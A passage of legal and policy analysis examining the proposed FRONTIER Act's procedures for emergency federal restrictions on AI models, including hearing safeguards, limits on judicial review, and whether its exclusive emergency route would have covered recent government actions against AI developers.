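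Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to show the developer the evidence, prove at the hearing that it was adequate, publish the final order, and notify Congress within three days of any emergency order. But the secretary, whom the president can dismiss at any time, could choose the hearing officer. Courts could not review a provisional order before a final one existed, except on a claim that the law itself, or the secretary's position under it, is unconstitutional. That exception does not clearly cover a claim that the secretary used a valid law to punish a company for its opinions.

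A judge might hear such a claim anyway, because the Supreme Court is reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims from court. Early access to a judge matters because a final ruling can take months. The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026) reports that a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk on March 26, about five months before the ruling that officials had acted illegally. Congress could fix the weakness by letting a developer ask a judge for temporary relief in the first few days of a provisional order.

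The FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue if the government used another route. This rule looks like a direct response to the June controls, but it might not have prevented them, because it applies only when officials rely substantially on a catastrophic risk, and the Amazon jailbreak seems to have been much less serious. Officials who cited an ordinary security concern could still use export law, so the government might face fewer limits when responding to a smaller danger than to a larger one.
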